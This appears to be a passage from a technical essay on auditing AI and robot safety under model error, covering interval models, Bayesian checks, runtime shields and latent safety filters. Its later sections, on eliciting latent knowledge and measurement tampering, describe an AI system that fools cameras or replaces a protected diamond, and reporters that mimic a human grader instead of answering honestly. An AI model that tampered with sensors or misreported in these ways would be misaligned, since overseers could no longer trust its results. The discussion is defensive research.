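In the real warehouse, low sun causes the misses, and each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The probability of three in a row is then 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81%, and the risk over 100 steps is about 8%. The camera misses people in 1% of steps in both the model and the real warehouse, so an auditor who checked only that rate would find no error. But right after a miss, the model predicts another with probability 0.01 when the real probability is 0.9, so the distance e is 0.89, which is too large for the bound to be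 useful.

This model left out the sun, but it could also have left out worn brakes, which might turn almost every approach to a person into a collision. More data of the same kind would make the overall frequencies more precise, but e would stay large until someone added the missing variable. Wang and colleagues point out that a learned model's internal state can be sufficient for its task and still lack a fact needed for safety. Two histories may lead to the same predicted reward but call for different actions, for example if an obstacle has just disappeared from view in one of them.

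People's behaviour can also change after e is measured. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles as they get used to them. Warehouse staff might likewise stop giving way to a vehicle that always brakes. Even a perfect measurement of e in the first month would then be little help in estimating e in the twelfth. Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers to assume that conditions will shift, since powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations. This seems right, and it limits the use of the (1 − e)ⁿ formula in their footnote, which gives a guarantee only if a limit on the error is already known.

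The difficulty is worse when the system under audit looks for situations that the model gets wrong. In the Hugging Face break-in, the validators' model of the package registry was accurate for ordinary downloads. But when an agent used the registry to reach another server, the model was wrong about the next state with probability close to 1, and the agent could choose when to do this.

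## Can the check be made to allow for model error?

An auditor who can't remove a model's error can still allow for it when checking the rule. In the warehouse model, the chance of a collision from "near" is exactly 0.001. If the auditor knows only that the true value lies between 0.0005 and 0.0015, she can check whether the rule holds for every value in that range.

### Intervals in place of single numbers

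A *Markov decision process* gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. In a *robust* version, the true probabilities can be any in a stated set. A common kind of robust model is the *interval* version, in which each probability has a lower and upper bound. In their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) credit much of the theory to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who worked independently.

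The verifier runs the usual backward recursion, but at every step it picks the probabilities within the intervals that make a collision most likely. It first gives each next state the lower end of its interval. The probabilities must add up to 1, so it gives what remains to the most dangerous next state until that state reaches its upper end, then to the second most dangerous, and so on. From "near", the lower ends are 0.9985 for "clear" and 0.0005 for "collision". The remaining 0.001 all goes to "collision", which brings it to 0.0015.

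The risk over 100 steps is 1.34% with the most dangerous choices and 0.45% with the least dangerous ones. The 1% limit lies between these values, so the verdict is "undecided".

| Collision chance from "near" | Risk over 100 steps | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 to 0.0008 | 0.18% to 0.72% | pass |
| 0.0005 to 0.0015 | 0.45% to 1.34% | undecided |
| 0.0012 to 0.0025 | 1.08% to 2.23% | fail |

The vehicle passes only if the upper end is below about 0.0011. Because this check accounts for where the error is, it is much tighter than the general error bound, which allows the risk to change by almost 5 percentage points for an error of 0.0005. The result also holds if the collision chance varies from step to step, for example as the brakes warm up, as long as it stays inside the interval.

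The method can be too pessimistic when several probabilities are uncertain. Suppose on busy days people approach with probability 0.12, but walk slowly, and a collision follows with probability 0.0008. On quiet days the probabilities are 0.08 and 0.0012. The risk is 0.85% on busy days and 0.88% on quiet days, so the vehicle keeps the rule on both. But an interval model allows any combination, including 0.12 with 0.0012, and reports a worst case of 1.27%.

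*Rectangularity* is the assumption that each row of the table can vary independently. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) explains that a model that keeps the links between rows gives less conservative answers but is harder to solve. According to Suilen and colleagues, even evaluating one fixed controller can be NP-hard without rectangularity, but it takes polynomial time with independent intervals. The pessimism that comes from assuming rectangularity is usually acceptable in a safety audit because, as with a sound abstraction, the worst it can cause is a false alarm.

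### What the intervals cost in data

Estimating the interval for a rare event takes a lot of data. Suppose the auditor watches 2,700 approaches to a person and sees no collision. If the chance of a collision were high enough to break the rule, a record with no collisions would occur less than 5% of the time. The vehicle therefore passes at 95% confidence.

However, a vehicle with a true collision chance of 0.001 keeps the rule but would complete 2,700 approaches without a collision only about 7% of the time. If collisions occur, the auditor needs far more data to show that their rate is below the limit. She would need more than 200,000 approaches to give this vehicle an even chance of passing. Those would include about 200 collisions, which no warehouse would accept.

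Most of this data is needed because the margin between 0.001 and 0.0011 is so thin. A vehicle with a true collision chance of 0.0001 per approach would complete the 2,700 approaches without a collision about 76% of the time. A developer who wants to pass such an audit would do better to build a vehicle whose risk is well below the limit than to collect more data on one that barely meets it.

The result also depends on the statistical formula. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are calculated directly from the probability of each possible count, because they are typically tighter than those from Hoeffding's inequality. The figure of 2,700 assumes this method. With Hoeffding's inequality, the same clean record would show only that the collision chance is below about 2.4%, and passing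 the vehicle would take about 1.2 million clean approaches. Some other formulas give even narrower intervals, but *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) avoids one of them, the Wilson interval, because it can fall short of its stated confidence, especially for probabilities near 0 or 1, which include collision rates.

If several probabilities are unknown, all the intervals must be right at once. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) divides the permitted chance of error equally among them. With ten unknown probabilities, each interval then needs 99.5% confidence instead of 95%, which raises the number of clean approaches required from 2,700 to about 4,700. That increase is modest compared with the work of collecting separate observations for every uncertain row, including rows for states that the vehicle rarely enters.

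A clean record also leaves the lower end of the interval at zero, so the data don't show whether a collision is possible. This doesn't matter over 100 steps, but for a rule with no deadline, the risk could be either 0 or 100%. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds that intervals that start at zero require different verification techniques. The standard definition that Suilen and colleagues give excludes such intervals.

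All these calculations assume that the recorded approaches are independent and that future ones will be like them. Low sun makes the warehouse camera's misses come in runs, and an interval around its overall miss rate wouldn't show this, however many steps it was calculated from.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address the related problem of moving a system to a new environment. They estimate intervals for a camera system's error rates in one environment and check the rule for the worst case within those intervals. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that its error rates fall within the original intervals. Wider intervals are more likely to contain the new error rates, but they also raise the worst-case risk. In one test, a neural network reads the position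 of a simulated car from images, and the car must rock back and forth to climb a hill.

This calculation gives a separate confidence for each state. Peper and colleagues combine them by taking the median, because states with little data would otherwise drag the result down. The median is reasonable for detecting changes in the environment, but it is a poor basis for a safety guarantee. Half of the states could have a lower confidence, and these may include the few that are one step from failure. Even the lowest confidence is too high as an overall figure. If 100 states each have an independent 99% chance of matching, the chance that all of them match is 37%.

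### Weighing several models

An interval treats all the values inside it alike. A Bayesian check instead gives each candidate model, or *theory*, a weight that depends on how well it has predicted the data. The auditor chooses a starting weight for each theory, called its *prior*, and multiplies it by the probability the theory assigned to that data. She then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

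Suppose she starts with two equally likely theories, with collision chances from "near" of 0.001 and 0.002. The risks over 100 steps are then 0.90% and 1.79%. The probability of 2,700 approaches without a collision is 6.7% under the lower value and 0.45% under the higher one, so after such a record the theories' weights become about 94% and 6%. The weighted average of the two risks is 0.95%, which is within the limit.

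If the weights are right, this average is the correct probability for a single run. But if a manufacturer sells a thousand vehicles of this design, there is a 6% chance that every one of them breaks the rule, and the average does not show this.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious check. It drops theories that fit the data too poorly to be plausible, then uses the highest estimate of harm from those that remain. If the correct theory is among them, the highest estimate can't be lower than the correct theory's estimate, even if most of the others predict less harm.

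The method ranks the theories by weight, from highest to lowest, and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true theory is never dropped, so that the bound is never too low.

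The proof uses Ville's inequality, which also justified the certificates for models that include chance. If the true theory produces the data, the reciprocal of its weight never rises on average. The probability that its weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. This holds even if the observations depend on each other, and no matter how many there are.

In the warehouse, each theory has a prior weight of 0.5, so for δ = 5% the auditor needs an α below 0.025. The theory with the higher collision chance still has 6% of the weight, so the auditor keeps it. The bound is 1.79%, and the vehicle fails the check.

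Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler rule for independent data. The rule picks the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm. They prove that its estimate of harm is never too low after enough observations, but the theorem doesn't give the number needed. After 2,700 clean approaches, this rule would pick the lower collision chance, because 0.94 × 0.90 is larger than 0.06 × 1.79. If the true chance were 0.002, the estimate would be half the real risk.

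They tested both rules in a small simulation. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown rewards, and the episode ended in an "explosion" if a reward exceeded a threshold. There were 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start. With α close to 0, the check rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. The theorem gives no guarantee once α exceeds 1/1,024, so a designer who raises α to make the agent more useful soon loses the guarantee.

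The main condition is that the true theory must be among those considered, with a prior weight above zero. Neither warehouse theory includes worn brakes, and no amount of data can move weight to a theory that isn't on the list. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the weight moves to the theories whose overall predictions are closest to the truth. This does little to ensure safety, because a theory can be accurate overall and still predict rare collisions badly.

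If an auditor reserves some weight for "none of the above", data can't reduce that weight in the usual way, because the entry makes no predictions. A cautious check that assumed the worst about this entry would reject every action.

A false theory can also make the same predictions as the true one. Bengio and colleagues compare the theory that a signal indicates harm with the theory that it indicates only that a sensor has recorded harm. No observation can distinguish the two while the sensor works. A small enough α keeps both theories. If tampering with the sensor counts as harm under the first theory, the check can then block an AI system's first attempt to tamper. This is an advantage over averaging, which could give the first theory too little weight to affect the decision.

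For a realistic set of theories, the weights are too hard to calculate exactly, so a neural network would have to estimate them. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in that estimate.

The same research group has since built a larger proposal, Scientist AI, on Bayesian reasoning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a system that favours simple theories consistent with the data and tracks how uncertain it is about which is correct. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a safety argument for the system's central part, a network that estimates the probability of statements about the world. A guardrail withholds an answer if the network predicts that giving it would raise the probability of harm too much.

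The paper's theorem bounds the probability that training produces a network which systematically underestimates harm. The bound is the product of two quantities: the largest share of such dangerous networks at any level of training error, and the factor by which training could increase that share. The paper argues that both are small but gives no measurements.

This doesn't solve the problem of model error. The theorem concerns safety as calculated from the ideal Bayesian weights, not safety in the real world. Whether the data are good enough for those weights to reveal the relevant hazards is, in the paper's words, "not settled by our theorems". The guardrail also uses the network's estimate of the averaged probability, with a margin for error, rather than the most pessimistic plausible theory. The 2024 method offers more protection to an auditor worried about a missing hazard, if at least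 one of its theories includes that hazard.

### Checking the model during operation

A runtime monitor can catch some model errors that nobody allowed for in advance. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, derives the monitor from the same model as the safety proof, which covers every run the model allows. A theorem prover turns the model into a formula that is true of two successive measurements only if the model allows a step from one to the other. As long as every observed step satisfies the formula, the proof covers the real run. ModelPlex can also produce a formula for checking the controller's commands before they take effect.

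In the model of the vehicle braking in front of a wall, the vehicle slows by at least 2 m/s every second, so the monitor checks that its speed falls by at least 0.2 m/s over a tenth of a second. Suppose the vehicle starts braking at 4 m/s, 5 metres from the wall. In the model, it stops within 4 metres. If the floor is wet and the brakes achieve only 1 m/s of slowing per second, half the expected minimum, the speed after a tenth of a second is 3.9 m/s instead of at most 3.8, and the monitor raises an alarm.

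The alarm is correct but comes too late to prevent a collision. On this floor the vehicle needs 8 metres to stop, and it is already braking as hard as it can, so it hits the wall at about 2.4 m/s. An alarm helps only if a safe fallback is still available and works in the conditions that made the model wrong. The designer could have the vehicle test its brakes at low speed before each shift. She could also make it start braking 8 metres from the wall, but that amounts to proving the rule for a more pessimistic model.

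Monitors are also much better at checking what can happen in one step than how often it happens. A single measurement can show that the brakes are too weak. But to detect that the collision chance is 0.002 instead of 0.001, a monitor would have to count collisions after they happen, and over 2,700 approaches the average count would be about five instead of three. For rare events, a monitor has to check for something that comes before the failure, such as a person closer than the model allows.

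### A robot with a safety shield

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) combines a check before deployment with one during operation. A large neural network interprets the robot's task and sends a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small network with two layers of 32 neurons. The small network also receives 11 distance readings from a laser scanner, and its output alone determines whether the robot turns left, turns right or goes forward.

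The rules forbid certain actions for certain readings. For example, if the scanner detects an obstacle within 0.2 metres on the left, the robot must not turn left or go forward. Before deployment, a verifier looks for regions of the input in which the small network obeys these rules whatever the large network sends it. A *shield* checks the robot's actions only outside those regions and replaces any that break a rule.

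For the physical robot, the verifier certified 77.1% of the input domain. The certificate is probabilistic because the verifier tests sample points in each region. Up to 0.5% of the certified volume may be wrongly certified, at a stated confidence of 97.6%. The 77.1% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the rules forbid nothing when all 11 readings exceed 0.2 metres. That is the case in about 47% of the domain if the readings range freely from 0 to 3 metres.

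The researchers then ran the robot for 18 episodes in a room of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres. With the shield on, it reached its goal in 61.1% of episodes and never collided. With the shield off, it had the same success rate but collided in 27.8% of episodes. They don't state how many episodes they ran without the shield, but 27.8% matches five out of 18.

If both groups had 18 episodes, this is fair evidence that the shield helps. If the shield made no difference, all five collisions would fall in the unshielded group only about 2% of the time. But 18 episodes are too few to establish a low collision rate. Even with no collisions in 18 independent episodes, the true rate could be as high as 15% at 95% confidence. Supporting a limit of 1% would take 299 collision-free episodes, as for the warehouse vehicle, and the result would apply only to similar rooms.

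The certificate doesn't fill this gap, because its rules concern actions and readings, not collisions. Drawing conclusions about collisions from those rules requires assumptions about the scanner. The scanner's 11 rays are about 6 centimetres apart at a distance of 0.2 metres, so a thin table leg could stand between two of them. If a ray returns no valid reading, the software records the maximum distance of 3 metres, treating a failed measurement as open space. A more cautious design would treat it as an obstacle.

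A robot following these rules can also run out of safe fallbacks. If there are obstacles within 0.2 metres on both sides, the rules together forbid turning left, turning right and going forward. Those are the robot's only actions, and it has no option to stop.

In simulation, the shield eliminated all rule violations but lowered the success rate. With one large network, the rate fell only from 73.1% to 71.3%. With another, a ready-made model for controlling robots from images and instructions, it fell from 80.1% to 68.2%. Corsi and colleagues call these drops small, which is hard to accept for the second network.

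The design keeps the main advantage of the quadcopter's tracking network, that the large network can't override the small one. A shield can also allow for faulty perception. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* estimates intervals for how often a perception system misreports the state, and blocks actions that could be unsafe for some values in those intervals. With less data the intervals are wider, so the shield blocks more actions.

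### Error bounds from physics

A monitor that compares predictions with observations can react only after a prediction has failed. It would be better to know in advance how wrong a prediction could be. Engineers have long been able to bound this error for *reduced-order models*, which describe a complicated physical system with a few numbers.

Ghosh gives the example of a model that controlled the cooling of a data centre. It condensed about 100 temperature measurements into at most ten numbers and predicted how the temperatures would respond to a new cooling setting. Before anyone acted on a prediction, the model gave a bound on its error. For settings within the range of the training data, the bound was a few percent. Outside that range it grew to around 10%, with larger errors in some places, and the predictions were valid for only tens of seconds. The system cut the energy used for cooling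 by tens of percent.

Ghosh argues that neural models have nothing equivalent. If several networks make different predictions, those predictions are more likely to be wrong, but the differences between them don't set an upper limit on the error. Some statistical methods guarantee how often an error stays within a stated range, but only if new situations resemble the old ones. A verified monitor can block what a neural model proposes, but someone still has to build a reliable model for the monitor to use.

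The contrast is real, but it makes the older models look somewhat better than they are. The data-centre model relied on constants that engineers had measured in that building, so its bound was partly empirical. Ghosh acknowledges that nobody had repeated the validation elsewhere. In many other cases, the bound covers only the difference between a simplified set of equations and the full set, not errors in the full equations. The classical methods also work badly for strongly nonlinear systems. Neural models can handle some of these systems and predict much further ahead, but they don't come with a certificate.

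Even a simple check of whether a model applies can be useful. A face-recognition system from 1991 compressed each image into a few numbers, reconstructed it, and rejected the image if the reconstruction differed too much from the original. Ghosh thinks this kind of check largely disappeared with neural networks. He would accept a model for a critical system only if, for every action it proposes, it can either predict the result within a certified tolerance or signal that it can't.

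He thinks the most achievable solution may be to have a neural model propose actions and a reduced-order model with known error bounds approve or veto them. That could work well in a data centre, where physics limits how quickly the air can heat up. It would help less with a warehouse vehicle, because no comparable equations predict when a worker will step out from behind a shelf.

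## Can the AI system's own predictions serve as the model?

Many robots and self-driving systems choose an action by predicting what it would lead to. An auditor could check the safety rule on those predictions instead of building a model of her own. This is tempting because the model already exists, and the developer has usually trained it on far more data than an auditor could collect. (Some AI systems have no such model to offer. Wang and colleagues point out in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that a network's broad ability to generate content doesn't establish that it predicts the effects of actions.)

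### From camera images to a safety value

A typical learned world model has two parts. An *encoder* turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called the *latent state*. A second network takes the latent state and a proposed action and predicts the next latent state. The system can feed each prediction back into this network to predict the results of a whole plan without carrying it out.

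Nobody can see from these numbers which latent states mean "collision", so developers need another way to define a state predicate. They label recorded moments as safe or unsafe and train a *failure classifier*, a function l that should be positive for safe latent states and negative for unsafe ones. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) builds a *safety value function* V on top of the classifier:

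V(z) = min{ l(z), max V(z′) }

Here z is the current latent state, z′ is the predicted next one, and the maximum is over the available actions. V(z) is the lowest value that l will reach in the future if the system acts as safely as it can. If V(z) is negative, the model predicts a failure that no action can prevent. A *latent safety filter* checks every proposed action by computing V at the predicted next state. The action goes ahead if V is above a threshold. Otherwise, a backup controller takes over.

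Any error in the world model carries over into V. In the earlier wet-floor example, the braking vehicle is 5 metres from the wall and needs 8 metres to stop. If l is the distance to the wall, a model trained on dry floors gives a V of 1 metre, because it predicts that the vehicle will stop after 4 metres. The classifier also can't distinguish a safe scene from a dangerous one if the encoder gives both the same latent state.

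V is also an approximation. The latent state in the 2025 work has 544 numbers, too many to compute V exactly, so a reinforcement learning algorithm estimates it by trial and error inside the model. The estimate can be too high even where the model is correct. A latent safety filter is therefore not a sound verifier, even of safety within the model.

Some learned models suit an auditor better than others. Wang and colleagues describe models that predict the positions of objects or which parts of space they will occupy, and a rule about collisions can refer to these directly. Models that generate video are easy for people to inspect, but a realistic video can still get the physics wrong. The game-playing program MuZero predicts only what it needs to choose good moves, and a similar model in a robot could omit a hazard.

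### Choosing the plan that looks best

A planner compares many plans and picks the one with the best predicted result. Some plans look good only because the model is wrong about them. Wang and colleagues note that optimization can therefore favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

Suppose a warehouse vehicle must stay at least 0.8 metres from people. It has 100 possible routes, all of which actually pass someone at 0.5 metres. The model's predictions of this distance are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. For a route picked at random, the model predicts a distance of at least 0.8 metres only 6.7% of the time. But the planner picks the route with the largest predicted distance, and that prediction averages about 1.0 metre. An auditor who checks the chosen route with the same model will wrongly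 pass it 99.9% of the time.

Rarely visited places are especially risky because the model has little data about them. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that seems to offer a high reward, and its model predicts that the shortcut is safe. But forklifts use the shortcut, and they did not appear in the training data.

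The predictions can also be biased from the start toward understating danger. *ICAT* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) tested models that generate video of a robot's possible futures, using cases based on real incident reports and safety manuals. The models often understated or omitted signs of danger and the severe results of hazardous actions. A planner using such a model would underestimate the harm from those actions. A controller trained on the model's predictions could learn the same bias and keep it after deployment, even if it no longer uses the model.

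### What the latent state leaves out

A wrong prediction can show up as an error, but if the latent state contains nothing about the hazard, the filter may receive no signal that anything is missing.

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. The filter succeeded in all 20 trials with both an ordinary camera and an infrared camera, but failed in 85% of trials with only the ordinary camera.

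The problem would have been hard to detect from an accuracy score. A simple classifier given the encoded camera image was right about whether the wax was too hot 87% of the time, mostly because the wax usually wasn't. When Kim and colleagues gave safe and overheated moments equal weight, accuracy fell to 63% (guessing would score 50%). They estimate that the ordinary image removes about 22% of the uncertainty about overheating, compared with 80% for the infrared image.

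In another test, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, so a spill was visible on camera only after it had happened. Over 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model with an added touch sensor made this mistake once. Training with the extra sensors also helped robots that used only a camera during operation, though their filters became more cautious.

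Even when the camera captures the hazard, the encoder may discard it. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, trained a world model to steer a simulated ball through a maze with a randomly placed block in plain view of the camera. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, rejecting the push in both scenes in 484 pairs and allowing it in both in the other 116.

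They compared this filter with two alternatives. One used a world model also trained to predict the safety labels, and the other used a separate, smaller encoder trained only on the labels.

| Source of the filter's latent state | Scene pairs told apart | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's world model | 0% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
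| World model also trained on safety labels | 10% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters accept about 2% of hazards because Mootz and colleagues set the thresholds by *conformal calibration*. They computed danger scores for 598 hazardous actions that they had not used in training, and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. The filter refuses any action that scores at or above the threshold. If a new hazard comes from the same source as these actions, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 599, so the filter accepts it with probability 11/599, or about 1.8%, however bad the classifier is.

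The guarantee holds, but only on average over all hazards. Most hazards in the maze involved walls, which the filter could infer from the ball's position and speed. The filter on the planner's latent state met the 2% limit overall while accepting more than 15% of the hazards that the block caused. An auditor who saw only the overall figure would not know that the filter could not detect the block. The guarantee also covers only the random pushes in the recorded data, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to a planner's chosen actions for future work.

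Information can also disappear during prediction. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* traces the loss of obstacle information in a simulated driving task to the network that predicts the next latent state, not to the encoder. The planner avoided obstacles only when the experimenters gave it the obstacles' coordinates.

### A diamond, a camera and a correct prediction

Even perfect predictions can mislead an auditor if they are about sensor readings. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's many devices in sequences that are often too complicated for people to follow. A learned model predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence, and the system carries out one whose predicted video would look good to a human judge.

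One sequence of actions might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The rule "the camera shows the diamond" then holds in both the model and the world, even though the diamond is gone. Comparing the predicted video with the real one won't reveal the problem, because they match.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends adding sensors to catch failures that leave every existing measurement in its normal range. Christiano and colleagues agree that many independent sensors are a good idea, but they don't want to rely on them because a capable enough system might find a plan that fools every sensor. People would need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

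*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* favors extracting information that the model already has. If the model correctly predicts that a tampered camera will still show a diamond after a theft, something inside the model must represent the tampering. A developer could add a *reporter*, which reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The developer would train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer.

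But two different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* puts what the model represents into human terms, so it would report the theft. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video, so it would report that the diamond is safe. Both give the same answers whenever people judge correctly. If the training data includes some human mistakes, the human simulator fits it better.

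*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this argument. It considers agents that perform optimally, by the standard used in training, however circumstances change. If the grader, whether a person or a program, makes mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every such agent will reproduce the grader's judgement instead of answering honestly. If the grader makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that doesn't favour some of these agents over others may still produce one that copies the grader.

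The theorem shows that training may produce a dishonest agent, but it doesn't estimate how often this would happen. It also assumes an agent that is optimal in all circumstances, which no real system is, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the inside of the network. But it means that a perfect record on checkable questions can't certify a reporter's answers to the uncheckable ones, which are the answers an auditor would need.

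Detecting tampering may be easier than extracting hidden knowledge in general. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) argues that real and faked good results may differ in structure if the measurements are detailed enough. For example, a camera and a floor sensor may both show an empty aisle because it is empty, or because someone tampered with both. Tampering gives the two readings separate causes instead of a shared one, and the network's internal computation might differ as a result. The paper calls this view "quite speculative" and leaves open whether reliable detection is always possible.

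More recent work shows that a world model can help when sensors are merely faulty. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, 2026) uses the mismatch between predicted and actual readings to reject noisy ones, which preserved the performance of simulated cars. This method wouldn't catch the theft, because the planner chose its plan for the video the model predicted, and the tampered camera then shows exactly that video. Friedl and colleagues still list practical training methods and benchmarks for this problem as future work.

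### Measuring the model's error as it happens

When the sensors do show what is happening, a filter can measure how wrong the model is and become more cautious. Cao and Bansal (2026) built such a filter in *When World Models Lie* and compared it with three existing ones.

The first experiment used a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle. The car's world model was trained on 1,500 runs at normal speed. The experiment then added a slippery zone that multiplies the car's speed by 1.5, so the car travels farther in each step than the model predicts. All three existing filters let the car collide with the obstacle.

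The original latent safety filter cannot adapt. A second filter, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), uses an ensemble of predictors and treats a state as unsafe if they disagree too much. In the slippery zone they hardly disagreed, and the disagreement score stayed below the alarm level until the crash. This is expected, since the predictors all had the same training data. If they all predict that the car will move 1 metre and it moves 1.5, each is wrong by half a metre but their disagreement is zero. The third filter, ACoFi, checks whether the value function's estimates are consistent from one step to the next. They stayed consistent for several steps in the zone because the value function and the estimates used to check it came from the same wrong model.

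Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures the prediction error at each step as the distance between the predicted latent state and the one that the encoder infers from the next observation. The filter draws a ball around its next prediction, with a radius based on recent errors, and searches the ball for the latent state with the lowest V. It uses this worst value to decide whether to intervene. When the car entered the slippery zone, the error rose sharply, the ball grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

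The radius comes from a method called *adaptive conformal inference*. The designer chooses a target α for how often the error may exceed the radius. The filter keeps a list of past errors and sets the radius so that a fraction αₜ of them lie above it. After each step it updates that fraction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how fast αₜ adjusts. Cao and Bansal used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05 in their experiments with a robot arm. Each miss therefore lowers αₜ by 0.04, which tends to enlarge the ball, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss.

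Over T steps, the share of misses is guaranteed to be within 17/T of the 20% target for these settings. This holds however the errors arise, even if they change abruptly, because the radius becomes infinite if αₜ falls to zero. In practice the filter needs a maximum radius, since a latent state far from the prediction may not correspond to any possible scene. Cao and Bansal choose the maximum from calibration runs, and this weakens the guarantee:

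P(share of misses ≤ α + α₁ + 17/T) ≥ 1 − α₂

The calibration settings α₁ and α₂ were 0.1 and 0.05 for the simulated arm, so for a run of 100 steps, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that at most 47% of steps are misses. For the physical arm, both settings were 0.25. A run of 100 steps lasts just under seven seconds on that arm, and the theorem guarantees with 75% probability that at most 62% of them are misses.

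Even a much tighter bound would not guarantee safety. It limits how often the prediction error exceeds a radius, but those errors could all occur just before a collision. V can also be wrong when the error stays within the radius, because the filter learned V from the same faulty model. The distance measures error only in what the latent state contains, so if the encoder drops the block in the maze, the distance will miss any error about the block. Cao and Bansal state that their method reacts to errors after they occur and provides no formal safety guarantee. They add that the theorem assumes deployment runs resemble the calibration runs, which may be false once the filter makes recovery moves.

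The experimental results are more encouraging than the theorem. The simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the model made only its ordinary errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to those of the other filters. Cao and Bansal then made the model worse by changing the length of its time step or delaying its images. The new filter then had the highest success rate, but the ensemble filter had the fewest failures because it intervened so often that the arm frequently stalled without finishing the task. An auditor concerned only with the rule would prefer the ensemble filter here, although it had failed completely with the car.

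The physical arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Under each of three conditions, the four filters each faced 20 recorded throws that had missed the bin and 20 that had gone in, for a total of 480 runs. All four rescued many of the failed throws under normal conditions. When the arm jerked the tomato out, only the new filter and the ensemble filter still rescued many. With images delayed by ten steps, or two-thirds of a second, the best of the older filters made half as many rescues as the new one. Each filter had only 20 failures to rescue per condition, so the difference was at most ten throws.

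Measuring the error directly seems clearly better than relying on an ensemble's agreement. But neither experiment tested the filter with a planner that searches the world model for plans that look good. The physical arm replayed recorded motions, and the simulated arm used a controller trained on examples.

### The system's model or an independent one?

An auditor who doesn't trust the system's predictions can build her own model. It will often be less accurate overall because she has less data. But for checking a plan, overall accuracy may matter less than whether her model makes the same mistakes as the system.

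In the example with 100 routes, if the auditor's model is exactly as accurate as the planner's but its errors are independent, it will wrongly pass the planner's chosen route 6.7% of the time instead of 99.9%. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they share some training data, the figure rises to about 39%. The advantage also shrinks if the developer can try again. With independent errors, the chance that at least one of ten different routes wrongly passes is about 50%. An auditor should therefore limit the number of attempts and keep her model away from the planner.

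An independent model can also be small, since it needs to represent only what the rule mentions. The separate encoder in the maze produced 20 numbers, compared with 192 for the planner's. It distinguished most of the scene pairs that the planner's latent state could not, and its filter blocked about half as many safe actions as the filter on that latent state. With the separate encoder's filter, the planner reached its goal in 72% of the episodes where that was possible, the same as with no filter, and collisions fell from 48% to 7% of all episodes. With the filter on its own latent state, the planner reached the goal in only 39%. These results come from one maze and one world model, but they are good evidence against assuming that the system's own model is the best one for checking it.

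The main difficulty is obtaining the labels. Mootz and colleagues used 3,000 simulated episodes, in which about 17% of the recorded actions were hazards. A simulated ball can safely hit a wall thousands of times, but a warehouse operator can't collect data by letting collisions with people happen. An auditor of a physical system would need a simulator, records of near misses or a hand-written model, each of which would have its own errors.

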